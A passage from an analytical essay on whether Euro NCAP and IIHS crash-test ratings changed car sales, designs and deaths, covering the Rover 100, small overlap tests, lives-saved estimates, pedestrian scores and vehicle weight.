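| Opening the driver's door afterwards | tools needed | tools needed | by hand |

The S40 weighed one and a half times as much as the Rover 100, and a bigger car has more room to crumple, so the S40's success did not prove that a small hatchback could do as well. After Euro NCAP added a fifth star, people still said that small cars couldn't earn the top rating. According to the European Commission, the Renault Modus became the first small car to earn five stars in November 2004.

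The S40 disproved the claim that four stars were impossible, but the ratings can't have made it safe. Nobody designs a car in five months, so Volvo must have settled the S40's structure before Euro NCAP published anything. The car is therefore a poor example of how quickly makers can respond to a clear target, though Van Ratingen and colleagues cite it as one.

### How much the rating hurt the Rover 100

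The Rover 100 is the standard example of a safety rating ending a car's production. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* (2017) reports that sales "tanked" and that Rover withdrew the car six months after the results. Honest John's *Rover Metro and 100*, a history on a classic car website, reports that orders dried up within days and left Rover no choice but to drop the car. But it also dates the end of production to 23 December 1997, more than ten months after Euro NCAP released the results.

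The Rover 100 was by then a very old car, a facelifted version of the Austin Metro, which had gone on sale in 1980. Green wrote in the week of the results that it was still on sale only because Rover couldn't afford to replace it. British sales had already fallen from 58,865 in 1994 to 52,392 in 1995 and 42,009 in 1996, while sales of the Fiesta rose. Rover planned to stop making the car when a new Mini arrived, in about 1998 or 1999.

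Those sales figures end in 1996, but the number of cars on the road gives a rough idea of what happened next. According to How Rare Is My Car's *How many Rover 100 Series are left?*, the number of Rover 100s with British road tax grew by 34,935 during 1996 and by 31,679 during 1997, the year of the crash test. The increase was 9 percent smaller in 1997, after sales had fallen 20 percent in 1996. If orders had nearly stopped in February 1997, more than 30,000 extra cars could hardly have reached the road by December.

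The count is an imperfect measure of sales, because some of the cars may have been ordered before the results came out, and dealers may have cut prices or registered unsold cars themselves. The British car market also grew by 7.2 percent in 1997 (The Independent, 1998), so the Rover's market share fell by more than 9 percent. Even so, the figures look more like a continuing decline than a collapse.

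Other badly rated cars stayed on the market, including the four hatchbacks with two stars. Rover kept making the 600, whose passenger compartment had also become unstable, until 1999, according to production figures from the Swedish owners' club Roverklubben. *Farewell to the Metro* (Prince, 1998), a newspaper article on the end of the Rover 100, blamed outdated design and better rivals and did not mention the crash test.

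The rating probably ended production of the Rover 100 a year or two early, perhaps because orders fell or because Rover did not want a one-star car in its showrooms. Either way, the example is weaker than its reputation suggests, because Rover had already decided not to replace the car directly.

### Did more stars mean fewer injuries?

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, checked Euro NCAP's star ratings against Swedish police reports of two-car crashes from January 1994 to March 2000. Like Kahane in the United States, they compared the two drivers in the same crash. For each group of cars, they divided the number of crashes in which the driver of the car in that group was severely or fatally injured by the number in which the other driver was, so a lower ratio means a safer car.

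| Stars | Crashes | Driver of this car badly hurt | Other driver badly hurt | Ratio | Ratio without the effect of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 1,227 | 754 | 816 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 226 | 135 | 146 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 267 | 127 | 208 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 59 | 31 | 48 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Part of that difference came from weight, since the three-star cars averaged 1,450 kg and the two-star cars 1,260 kg. They estimated that every 100 kg changes a driver's risk by 7 percent. After adjusting for weight, the advantage over two-star cars shrinks to 16 percent for three-star cars and 21 percent for four-star cars.

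The four-star result rests on only 59 crashes. Lie and Tingvall, unlike Kahane, did not adjust for the drivers' age or sex. They found no difference in minor injuries. They could not assess the one-star grade because the Rover 100, the only car to have received it, was never sold in Sweden. Lie worked for the Swedish road administration, which helped found Euro NCAP.

Lie and Tingvall warned against taking their result as proof that the stars predict injuries, especially for a single model. A maker that cares about safety will tend to do well both in the tests and on the road, but a car designed purely for the tests might not do well on the road. They also looked for signs that highly rated cars were too stiff for milder crashes and found none, although their method could not cover the mildest crashes.

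Bigger claims for the programme are harder to support. Global NCAP, an international body that promotes crash ratings, announced in 2017 that Euro NCAP's tests had helped save 78,000 lives, but that figure is an estimate of all car occupant deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015. In *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, Ward (2018), the organisation's secretary general, credited the European Union's legal crash tests, in force from October 1998, with halving occupant deaths and saving tens of thousands of lives. The ratings and the law arrived within two years of each other and used the same basic tests, so their effects are hard to separate.

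### Raising the bar

By 2007 many cars earned five stars for protecting adults. As in the United States, buyers could no longer learn much from the grades, and newspapers and broadcasters were losing interest in the results. Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings with a single overall one in 2009 and has kept adding to it.

| Year | Change to the rating |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Optional side crash into a pole, to test head protection |
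| 2002 | Credit for seat belt reminders |
| 2003 | Separate stars for protecting children |
| 2009 | One overall rating, including whiplash and crash avoidance equipment |
| 2014 | Automatic emergency braking |
| 2020 | Frontal crash into a moving barrier instead of a fixed one |
| 2026 | Four parts: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety |

Euro NCAP now updates its requirements every three years (Euro NCAP, *Car safety testing*), so the meaning of five stars changes and buyers have to check the year of a rating. NHTSA fixed its baseline in 2008 to avoid this problem. Euro NCAP addresses the problem partly by retesting or regrading old models. It did so in 2017 because carmakers were keeping cars on sale for longer with only minor facelifts (Euro NCAP, *Fading Stars*, 2017).

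European law moved much more slowly. The crash standards of October 1998 applied at first only to new designs, and existing designs had until October 2003, a minister told parliament (Hansard 1998). Rover could legally have kept selling the 100 unchanged for more than six years after its one-star result. Makers need time to redesign cars that a new law would ban. Euro NCAP's members can introduce a new protocol faster because it doesn't ban any cars and they can agree on it without passing a law.

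But governments had already done much of the work that made this speed possible. A committee of European governments had been developing crash tests since the early 1970s, and Euro NCAP took its first procedures from that research.

### Carmakers as sponsors

Carmakers soon dropped their opposition and began paying for tests of their own cars. Each member of Euro NCAP still sponsors at least one model a year, but a maker can also nominate a car and pay to have it tested and assessed and the results published. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, the sponsor normally chooses the laboratory. Bond rating agencies are also paid by the firms they grade.

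Several rules limit what a sponsor can gain. No brand may use the same laboratory more than three times in a row. According to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*, the organisation generally buys test cars anonymously from dealers if the model is already on sale, and otherwise picks them at random from early production. If a test car turns out to contain prototype parts, its maker faces a retest and stricter selection for its next two models. A maker unhappy with a result can ask for another test only if it finds the cause, changes production, updates the cars it has already sold and pays for the work.

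A carmaker that expects a bad score could still try to avoid a test. The rules on this are muddled, since a sponsor may not cancel its agreement but may withdraw and pay the costs so far. As a safeguard, a Euro NCAP member can pay for the test if a model has no rating six months after it first reaches the road. Carmakers also can't seek a better Euro NCAP rating from a rival agency, as bond issuers can with credit ratings.

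Comparing the scores of cars sponsored by makers with those of cars sponsored by members would reveal little about bias, because makers probably sponsor the cars they expect to do well.

Euro NCAP also depends on carmakers for technical data and predicted results in parts of the assessment. If a maker sponsoring its own car withholds them, testing cannot start. Industry has also helped develop the tests. According to van Ratingen and colleagues, Volvo and the parts suppliers Continental and Bosch supported some of the projects behind the 2014 emergency braking tests. These companies knew the technology well, but they also stood to sell more of it once the rating rewarded cars that had it.

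## The insurers' small overlap test: did ratings change sales and designs?

Insurers fund IIHS, so its testers are much less dependent on carmakers. Three insurance associations with 80 percent of the US car insurance market between them founded it in 1959 (Duong and Scott, 2025, *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*). Insurers pay for many of the injuries and much of the damage that crashes cause, so safer cars mean smaller claims. No single insurer would gain much from funding crash tests alone, because safer cars also save its competitors money. A joint body spreads the cost over the companies that benefit. IIHS still bases some of its grades on carmakers' own test data, which it checks.

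IIHS began rating cars in 1995 with a 40 percent offset crash much like Euro NCAP's. It grades each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. By 2012 nearly every car was rated good, but frontal crashes were still killing people in those cars. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured the driver involved only the front corner of the car.

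The small overlap test, introduced that year, imitates such a crash. Only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid, 5-foot-tall barrier at 40 mph. The barrier often misses the stiff rails that absorb most of the energy in other frontal crashes, so the passenger compartment has to withstand it. The grade depends on how far the compartment caves in, the readings from a dummy the size of an average man, and engineers' judgment of how well the belt and air bags controlled the dummy's movement.

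IIHS published the first results, for 11 luxury and near-luxury cars, on 14 August 2012. Claims Journal (2012) lists only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 as good. The Mercedes-Benz C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models were rated poor.

### What dealers reported

IIHS then commissioned a telephone survey of Volvo's American dealers, which Cicchino (2012) reports in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*. Interviewers reached 206 of the 314 dealers, and 158 gave sales figures for the weeks before and after the release. Their S60 sales rose 41 percent, from 267 cars to 376, and their total Volvo sales rose 18 percent, from 809 to 956.

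Volvo's sales were poor in the week before the release, which makes the increase look bigger. The 156 dealers who gave figures for four weeks had sold many more cars one week earlier.

| Week in 2012 | Volvo S60 | All Volvos | S60 as share of all Volvos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July–4 August | 317 | 1,046 | 30% |
| 5–11 August | 261 | 798 | 33% |
| 12–18 August (results published) | 329 | 822 | 40% |
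| 19–25 August | 369 | 944 | 39% |

Measured from the first of these weeks, S60 sales rose by only 16 percent, and total Volvo sales fell by 10 percent. The S60's share of Volvo's sales is more informative because a good or bad week for the whole brand hardly affects it. That share jumped when the results came out, so something drew customers to the S60.

The rating is the most likely explanation. Television and other broadcasts carried the results 2,550 times, and 68 percent of the dealers said customers had mentioned Volvo's recent crash tests. Volvo also issued a press release about the rating on the same day. Such publicity is part of how a rating works. However, the survey did not cover prices, so a discount on the S60 that month remains a possible separate explanation.

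The next survey is less convincing. In May 2013 IIHS published results for small SUVs, and the press singled out the Subaru Forester as a good performer and the Jeep Patriot as a poor one. *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales* (Cicchino, 2013) reports interviews with 275 dealers for each brand. Sales figures came from 261 of the Subaru dealers and 269 of the Jeep dealers.

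| | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | 1,243 | 1,422 | +14% |
| All Subarus | 3,970 | 4,397 | +11% |
| Jeep Patriot | 426 | 419 | −2% |
| All Jeeps | 2,314 | 2,325 | +1% |

The Forester's share of Subaru sales barely moved, from 31 to 32 percent. The later week also included the Saturday of Memorial Day weekend, when many dealers hold sales. Jeep sold hardly any more cars that week, so the holiday may not explain Subaru's increase, but a good week for the whole brand is weak evidence that buyers were responding to one model's crash test. (They may have taken the Forester's grade as a sign that all Subarus were safe.)

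The Patriot's poor grade seems to have done it no harm. Only 38 percent of Jeep dealers knew about it, while 93 percent of Subaru dealers knew about the Forester's grade. Fourteen Jeep dealers said that a customer had second thoughts because of the crash tests. More of them, 12 percent, said that customers had cited Jeep's recent crash-test performance as a reason to consider buying one. This casts some doubt on what the dealers remembered or what the customers knew.

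The surveys support the claim that a well-publicised good result can bring in customers for a week or two. That is narrower than "Safety sells," as Adrian Lund, the president of IIHS, said in IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013). Neither survey followed sales beyond that period, so some buyers may only have bought sooner than they had planned. Apart from Jeep, neither covered rival brands with similar cars.

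A bad grade can apparently hurt sales badly if enough people hear about it. Volkswagen's Passat failed a Chinese insurers' small overlap test in 2019, which caused a public outcry. Motor1 reports that Passat sales in China fell 32 percent in 2020, although Volkswagen fixed the car that year for about 400 yuan ($62) each and it passed a retest. The pandemic accounts for some of the fall, but the whole Chinese car market shrank by only 6.8 percent. According to Business Recorder's *Wolfsburg, we have a problem*, sales rose 1.5 percent at Volkswagen's other main Chinese venture, whose cars were not involved in the controversy, though it had also launched new SUVs. Volkswagen blamed the slump at the venture that makes the Passat mainly on the crash test.

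### What a safety badge is worth

IIHS also combines its grades into an annual award, the Top Safety Pick. In *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) used five years of American sales to estimate how buyers respond to the award and how many lives a more detailed rating would save. To do this, they needed to know how safe each car really was.

Death rates alone can't separate the effect of a car from the effect of its driver, because careful people may choose cars with badges. Liu and colleagues therefore used the cut-offs in the grading. In the IIHS side crash test, for example, a car gets the top grade for structure if the pillar between its doors ends up at least 12.5 cm from the centre line of the driver's seat. A car that measures 12.4 cm is almost exactly as safe but gets a lower grade, so it may not get the badge. Buyers see the badge but hardly ever the measurement.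 If drivers of the car with the badge die less often, the difference presumably comes from the drivers.

Liu and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of driver deaths from 2005 to 2017 that included both the badge and the detailed crash measurements. The model also accounted for the car's age, its design year and changes in road conditions. With the measurements held constant, drivers of cars with a badge were about 22 percent less likely to die, which Liu and colleagues attribute to safer habits. They then gave every car the same average value for the badge, so that the model predicted a typical driver's risk of dying in each car.

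This challenges studies that compare two drivers in the same collision, such as Lie and Tingvall's in Sweden. Liu and colleagues examined 3,741 such collisions in the United States and found that the badge still helped predict which driver died, even after they accounted for the measurements. Comparing drivers in the same crash may not remove the effect of differences in driving, because the faster car can go on to roll over or leave the road.

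The badge could also reflect real differences between cars. The model's measurements came only from the 40 percent offset test and the side test, but IIHS bases the award on its tests, and it began testing roof strength in 2009 and small overlap crashes in 2012. A car with a strong roof could have a badge and a low death rate without having careful drivers. Some of the 22 percent is probably due to protection that the model left out.

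The demand model assigns each car a value to each household, which depends on the car's price, size, running costs, power and badge. Richer households mind the price less, and tastes also vary with education, children and whether the household is rural. If u is the value of a car to a household, the probability that it buys car j in a given month is:

P(j) = e^(u_j) / (1 + sum of e^(u_k) over all cars k on sale)

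The 1 stands for not buying a new car. Liu and colleagues chose the weights that best reproduced monthly sales of 1,727 models and model years between 2013 and 2017. Carmakers can charge more for popular cars, so the researchers estimated the effect of price partly from exchange rates, which change the cost of imported parts without changing how much people like a car.

Buyers did value the badge. In a simpler version of the model, which compares each car with other years of the same nameplate, a badge goes with about 38 percent more sales when price and other features are equal. That is much stronger evidence than two weeks of dealers' figures, although cars tend to earn badges when makers redesign them, and a redesign improves other things too. Duong and Scott try to get around this by using yearly changes in the award's criteria. Buyers used the simplest rating and ignored the detail,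 since the average of a car's grades on the separate tests had no clear effect on sales once the model included the badge.

Liu and colleagues then simulated replacing the badge with a continuous score based on each car's predicted death rate.

| Simulated change | Fall in driver deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous score, prices unchanged | 7.4% | 4.8–10.1% |
| Continuous score, makers adjust prices | 5.2% | 2.5–8.1% |
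| Better badge, for the same share of cars | 3.8% | 1.8–5.9% |

Deaths fall by less if prices adjust, because makers discount the cars that turn out to be less safe. Roughly 25,000 people die in vehicles each year in the United States, so a 7.4 percent fall would save 1,850 lives a year once new cars have replaced the old ones. About half of that gain would come from a badge that went to the right cars. The existing badge can go to a car that just clears every cut-off but not to one that does very well on most measures and badly on a few.

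The simulation assumes that people would respond to a number as readily as they do to a badge. That is doubtful because they ignored the separate test grades, though one prominent number would be easier to use than several grades. To convert the badge into a score, Liu and colleagues used the actual gap in death rates between cars with the badge (7.88 drivers per million cars each quarter) and cars without it (9.95). That 21 percent gap is about as large as the effect they attributed to driving habits, so it may exaggerate how much safer the badged cars were.

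The simulation keeps every car's design fixed, so it leaves out an advantage that coarse grades may have. A maker whose car would fall slightly short of the badge has a strong reason to improve the car, perhaps stronger than if each small improvement earned a slightly better score. Once the car has the badge, its maker has no reason to improve it further. A badge therefore works best if the testers set the cut-off where many makers can just reach it, but they have to guess where that is. Liu and colleagues estimate that a badge is worth $48 million in profit for the median car over its first two years, but under $17 million for a quarter of cars and over $128 million for another quarter.

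They could not estimate what safety improvements cost, so they asked how much less safe cars would have to become to cancel the benefit of a continuous score. Cars with a badge would have to lose 23.6 percent of their safety advantage over the average car without one. They think makers are unlikely to react that strongly to a change of format, which seems reasonable, but they can't test it with their data.

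### Stronger on the driver's side

Carmakers reacted to the small overlap test faster and more visibly than car buyers did. Only about 10 percent of the first vehicles IIHS tested were rated good, and 40 percent were rated poor. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those were rated good afterwards, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Manufacturers usually strengthened the passenger compartment with different materials or a few extra millimetres of metal. No law required these changes, and only IIHS ran the test.

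IIHS had run the test only on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. Its engineers then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

| Small SUV | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | good | good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | good | acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | good | acceptable |
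| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | good | acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | good | marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | good | marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | good | poor |

The passenger's side of the RAV4 caved in 13 inches further than the driver's side, and the door opened. On the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. With the bumper covers removed, both cars had visibly different structures on the left and right. The Forester, whose good grade had interested so many Subaru customers, looked symmetrical but wasn't equally strong on both sides.

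This is designing to the test, since a passenger who relied on the car's good grade would have been misled. But it is a mild case, because drivers were better protected. IIHS also shares the blame, since its chief research officer, David Zuby, said it had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance or to the structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals.

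The engineers also ran the older 40 percent offset test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Organisations in countries that drive on the left run that test on the right side, where the driver sits, so a car sold worldwide has to be strong on both sides. When several organisations test slightly different things, it is harder for carmakers to design for just one of them.

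IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. Ten of the 13 midsize cars in the first group tested were rated good, and structure was no longer the main problem. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) quotes an IIHS engineer who thought air bags and belts now needed the most urgent work. Soon virtually every vehicle was rated good on both sides, and IIHS merged the two ratings in 2024. IIHS keeps its award useful by raising the requirements. Its 2026 award had stricter rules on back-seat protection and crash avoidance, and 45 vehicles won it, down from 66 the year before (Kelley Blue Book (2026)).

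Drivers appear to have benefited from the redesigns. IIHS compared driver deaths with the number of police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for the type and weight of the vehicle and for who was driving. In these crashes, drivers of vehicles with a good small overlap grade were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. The reduction was 11 percent for an acceptable grade and 5 percent for a marginal one. The study included every frontal crash because crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the benefit in the crashes that the test imitates may be much larger.

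### The $538 billion estimate

In June 2026 IIHS announced that its tests had saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, worth $538 billion. The estimate comes from three of its own staff, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*. For each of five tests, they compared deaths per registered vehicle in cars with a good grade and in all other rated cars. The proportion by which the rate was lower in the good cars is the effectiveness, E. If F is the number of deaths in a year, G the share of rated cars on the road that are good and G₀ the share when the test began, then:

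Lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

Dividing F by (1 − E × G) gives the number of deaths there would have been with no good cars, and the rest of the formula gives how many of those deaths the additional good cars prevented. If good cars have a 20 percent lower death rate, their share has grown from 10 to 90 percent, and 1,000 people died this year, the formula gives 195 lives saved.

| Test | Lives saved, 1999–2024 |
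|---|---|
| 40 percent offset | 24,920 |
| Side | 18,224 |
| Driver-side small overlap | 3,592 |
| Roof strength | 1,432 |
| Passenger-side small overlap | 185 |

The small overlap tests account for only 8 percent of the total, partly because they are recent, and old cars stay on the road for years.

The formula credits the tests with every increase in the share of good cars, but makers were also responding to new laws, the government's star ratings and foreign tests. Schumacher and colleagues tried to allow for some of this by leaving out cars without front air bags and, from the 2008 model year, cars without side air bags and stability control. They also argue that the star ratings had already had their effect before the IIHS tests began. NHTSA's researchers were more cautious in 2024. Except for the first few years of the star ratings' crash tests, they declined to estimate how many lives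 either organisation's ratings had saved, because their totals already counted the improvements that carmakers were making at the same time.

The effectiveness figures are also doubtful. Schumacher and colleagues separated people with seat belts from those without, but did not adjust for the driver's age or sex or for the car's weight. For the driver-side small overlap test, they found an effectiveness of 20 percent for people with belts and 25 percent for those without. This is well above the 12 percent in the earlier IIHS study, which did make those adjustments, though they call it only slightly higher. The earlier study also compared good cars only with poor ones, which should have given a higher figure. Deaths per registered car also depend on how far and how carefully people drive. With 12 percent instead of 20, the example above gives 108 lives instead of 195. For the other tests, the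 figures are mostly closer to those of earlier studies.

Other choices lower the estimate. It leaves out cars that IIHS never rated and deaths in which seat belt use was unknown. It also takes side air bags as given, although the tests probably encouraged makers to fit them.

Schumacher and colleagues converted lives saved into dollars using the US government's figure for what society would pay to prevent one death, which rose from $2.7 million for 1999 to $13.7 million for 2024. Their range of $323 billion to $753 billion reflects only different values for a life and leaves out uncertainty about the number of lives saved.

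IIHS also calculates a nearly 900-fold return on the $600 million that insurers contributed. That calculation leaves out what carmakers spent on stronger cars and passed on to buyers. If each of the roughly 15 million new vehicles sold in the United States every year needed a fix as cheap as the Passat's, the total cost would exceed $900 million a year, more than insurers paid over the whole period. The benefits could still far exceed the costs, but the return would be much lower than 900-fold.

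*Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), an academic study of the 1995 test, gives a more modest picture of what IIHS achieved. It found that makers redesigned unusually many cars in 1995, apparently to prepare for the test, which IIHS had announced in advance. Cars redesigned before that year showed no trend in how well they protected drivers in head-on collisions, but later designs steadily improved. The study controlled for drivers' characteristics, weight, air bags and belts. Because makers could time their redesigns to suit the test, it also used each model's normal redesign schedule to predict when a new version was due. It estimates that the later designs reduced driver deaths in head-on collisions by 10 percent between 1991 and 2011, a fifth of the total fall. Some of that reduction may be due to the government's star ratings, which first appeared on 1994 models, rather than to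 the IIHS test.

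## Pedestrian scores and vehicle weight: ratings and people who are not the buyer

Nearly all the lives in those estimates belong to people inside the rated cars. A stronger passenger compartment protects the buyer or their family, while a softer bonnet protects people the car hits. Bystander harm is harm to people who neither bought nor used a product (economists call it a negative externality). Buyers who think only of their own safety have no reason to pay to reduce it. Ratings have dealt with two kinds of bystander harm from cars: the injuries a car's front causes to pedestrians, and the danger a heavy car poses to people in lighter ones.

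### Separate pedestrian stars, 1997 to 2008

Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests imitate a collision at 40 km/h. A child-sized and an adult-sized dummy head hit the bonnet and windscreen, and dummy legs hit the bumper and the bonnet's front edge. For most of the programme's history, the head tests were worth 24 points and the leg tests 12. According to Global NCAP, no car in the first release in 1997 scored more than two points for pedestrian protection, not even the two cars that earned three stars for protecting occupants.

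Until 2009 Euro NCAP gave pedestrian protection its own star rating, so buyers could have chosen cars by it. In *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, matched these ratings to new cars sold in the European Union in the first nine months of 2008.

| New cars sold in the EU, 2008 | Adult occupants | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
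| Average share of available points | 88% | 36% |
| Cars with 5 stars | 53% | about 0% |
| Cars with 4 stars | 31% | about 0% |
| Cars with 3 stars | 7% | 21% |
| Cars with 2 stars | 1% | 42% |
| Cars with 1 star | 0% | 29% |

The European Commission called the car industry's response on pedestrian protection "very poor" and expected it to improve only when a law took effect. Just Auto reported that Euro NCAP thought carmakers were pursuing high scores for adult occupants "to attract consumers" and skimping on other areas.

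Carmakers were capable of much better pedestrian scores. *Correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP...* (Pastor, 2013) lists the 2004 BMW 5 Series with 2 points and its 2010 successor with 28. The changes were also often cheap. *Trends in Pedestrian Protection for Vehicles Rated by Australasian NCAP* (Paine et al., 2019) cites a British estimate that meeting an international pedestrian standard would cost €27 for a small family car and €47 for a large SUV.

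Even buyers who took safety seriously paid little attention to pedestrians. In 2008, Sweden had the EU's highest share of cars with five stars for occupants but almost the lowest share with three stars for pedestrians, partly because Swedes bought large cars. Sweden ranked fifth if cars with two pedestrian stars are also counted. The Swedish Road Administration, which had helped found Euro NCAP, required five occupant stars for every car it rented for official business. It asked for two pedestrian stars, and only on rentals longer than six months.

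### One grade for occupants and pedestrians

Euro NCAP switched to a single overall rating in 2009 to change this. *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP* (van Ratingen, 2008), written by its secretary general, explained that success in protecting adults was hiding slower progress elsewhere. Adult protection made up 50 percent of the new score, child and pedestrian protection 20 percent each, and safety equipment, such as stability control, 10 percent.

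With a weight of only 20 percent, a maker could have offset a bad pedestrian score with good results elsewhere. Euro NCAP therefore also set a minimum for each area and raised the pedestrian minimum in steps. The Audi Q5, for example, scored 92 percent for adults, 84 percent for children, 32 percent for pedestrians and 71 percent for safety equipment, according to Euro NCAP (2010). Its overall score was:

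0.5 × 92 + 0.2 × 84 + 0.2 × 32 + 0.1 × 71 = 76.3 percent

| Rules for | Overall score needed for 5 stars | Pedestrian minimum for 5 stars | Stars for the Q5's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 70% | 25% | 5 |
| 2010 | 75% | 40% | 4 |
| 2012 | 80% | 60% | 3 |

Under the 2010 rules, the Q5's overall score would still have been high enough for five stars, and it would have lost a star only because its pedestrian score was below the minimum. Euro NCAP said it believed that car buyers were interested in the safety of other road users, but the new scheme could work even if they weren't. A maker that wanted to advertise five stars had to make the car's front end safer for pedestrians, so a buyer who wanted five stars to protect their family also got a car that was safer for strangers.

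Pedestrian scores then rose quickly. New models averaged 26.8 of the 36 points in 2017, or 74 percent, almost twice the average of a decade earlier (Euro NCAP, *2017 – The Year in Numbers*, 2018). Fourteen of that year's 51 new models had bonnets that pop up in a collision to cushion the pedestrian's head. Euro NCAP had begun testing automatic braking for pedestrians in 2016, and 31 of the 51 already had it as standard. In results from December 2025, the Mazda CX-5 scored 93 percent for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, while the Deepal S05 scored 94 percent for adult occupants (Euro NCAP). These are high scores from one batch of cars, and the tests have changed a lot since 2008, but good pedestrian scores are no longer rare.

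The star ratings don't account for all of the improvement, because European law changed over the same years. The first EU pedestrian requirements applied to new designs from October 2005, and a broader regulation followed in 2009. Australia is a useful comparison because its government considered a pedestrian standard in 2011 and dropped it. Paine and colleagues found that the average pedestrian score of cars rated there still rose from 7.5 points in 2001 to 18 in 2011 and 25 in 2017. A car that just meets the international standard scores about 18, so they attribute most of the later improvement to the ratings. From 2012 the Australian programme also required a minimum pedestrian score for five stars. That year, the mining company BHP began to insist on five-star vehicles.

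This evidence is suggestive at best. Most cars sold in Australia are also sold in Europe or Japan, so their makers had to meet foreign laws anyway. Two members of the research team had tested cars for the Australian programme. The averages come from a straight line fitted to all the scores, which can't show whether progress sped up after 2012. Still, a law that requires 18 points doesn't explain why makers went on to reach 25.

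Makers had argued that tall vehicles could not score well on pedestrian protection, and the Australian programme gave such vehicles easier targets. Soon afterwards the Ford Ranger, a pickup designed in Australia, earned the highest pedestrian score Euro NCAP had yet given to any vehicle. Like the Volvo S40, it undermined the claim that a good score was impossible.

### Do the points protect pedestrians?

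Pastor checked the scores against German police records of 7,576 urban collisions from 2009 to 2011, each between a rated car and a pedestrian aged 6 to 64. In daylight, a pedestrian hit by a car with 5 points had a 0.58 percent chance of dying, compared with 0.37 percent for a car with 22 points. That is a 35 percent lower risk. The chance of serious injury fell from 27.4 to 22.9 percent.

Pastor adjusted for lighting and for engine type and size, but not for how people drove. His results suggest that driving matters, since pedestrians did better when hit by cars with bigger engines, and he thinks the drivers of those cars were more careful. If careful drivers also chose cars with better pedestrian scores, the scores look more protective than they are.

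He found no benefit from the first EU pedestrian law. But his model also included the Euro NCAP score, so any lives the law saved by raising scores would be counted as an effect of the score. His study therefore doesn't show that the rating worked and the law failed.

Better car fronts also have a limited effect. More than half of the pedestrians killed were 65 or older, and many others died on rural roads, where Pastor assumed that cars were going too fast for a softer bonnet to help. He estimated that if every car had 22 points, pedestrian deaths in collisions with cars would fall by 6 percent and serious injuries by 9 percent. Automatic braking could help in more of these cases because it can prevent the collision or slow the car before impact.

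### American ratings and pedestrians

American ratings left pedestrians out for much longer. According to Duong and Scott, the IIHS award for model years 2015 to 2019 depended on up to eight tests, none of which measured harm to pedestrians, though the tests came to include headlights, which help drivers see them. IIHS added automatic braking for pedestrians to the award's requirements for 2020.

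NHTSA's five stars still cover only the people in the car. Its first pedestrian results, for 2027 models, came out nearly 30 years after Euro NCAP's. They only identify the models that met NHTSA's criteria. Europe's experience before 2009 suggests that few Americans will choose a car by a separate pedestrian result. Many carmakers may meet the criteria anyway, because they sell the same models in Europe.

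### Why the stars leave out weight

Weight is a harder problem, because the feature that protects the buyer is the one that endangers other people. Suppose a 3,000-pound car and a 4,000-pound car meet head-on, each at 35 mph, and stay locked together. The wreck keeps moving in the heavier car's direction at:

(4,000 × 35 − 3,000 × 35) / 7,000 = 5 mph

The heavier car's speed changes by 30 mph and the lighter car's by 40 mph. The wall test can't show the heavier car's advantage, because it imitates a crash between identical cars. NHTSA therefore tells buyers to compare overall scores only between cars of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other. For Euro NCAP scores, ETSC gives a limit of 150 kg.

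Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, used police reports of crashes in eight American states to measure the danger vehicles pose to other people. They found that an extra 1,000 pounds in one vehicle raises the probability of a death in the other by 47 percent. The risk is even higher if the heavier vehicle is an SUV, pickup or minivan.

Anderson and Auffhammer checked whether drivers of heavy cars crash harder. When two vehicles of equal weight collided, heavier pairs had no more deaths than lighter ones, which suggests that the drivers were not the cause. They also got a similar estimate using the number of people in the striking vehicle, since passengers add weight without changing the model.

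Drivers seldom pay for the danger their vehicles pose to other people. They are liable only if they were negligent, and the insurance they must carry is small compared with the value of a life. In 2010, 44 states set the minimum liability coverage at $25,000 or less for each person injured, while the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million.

### The arms race

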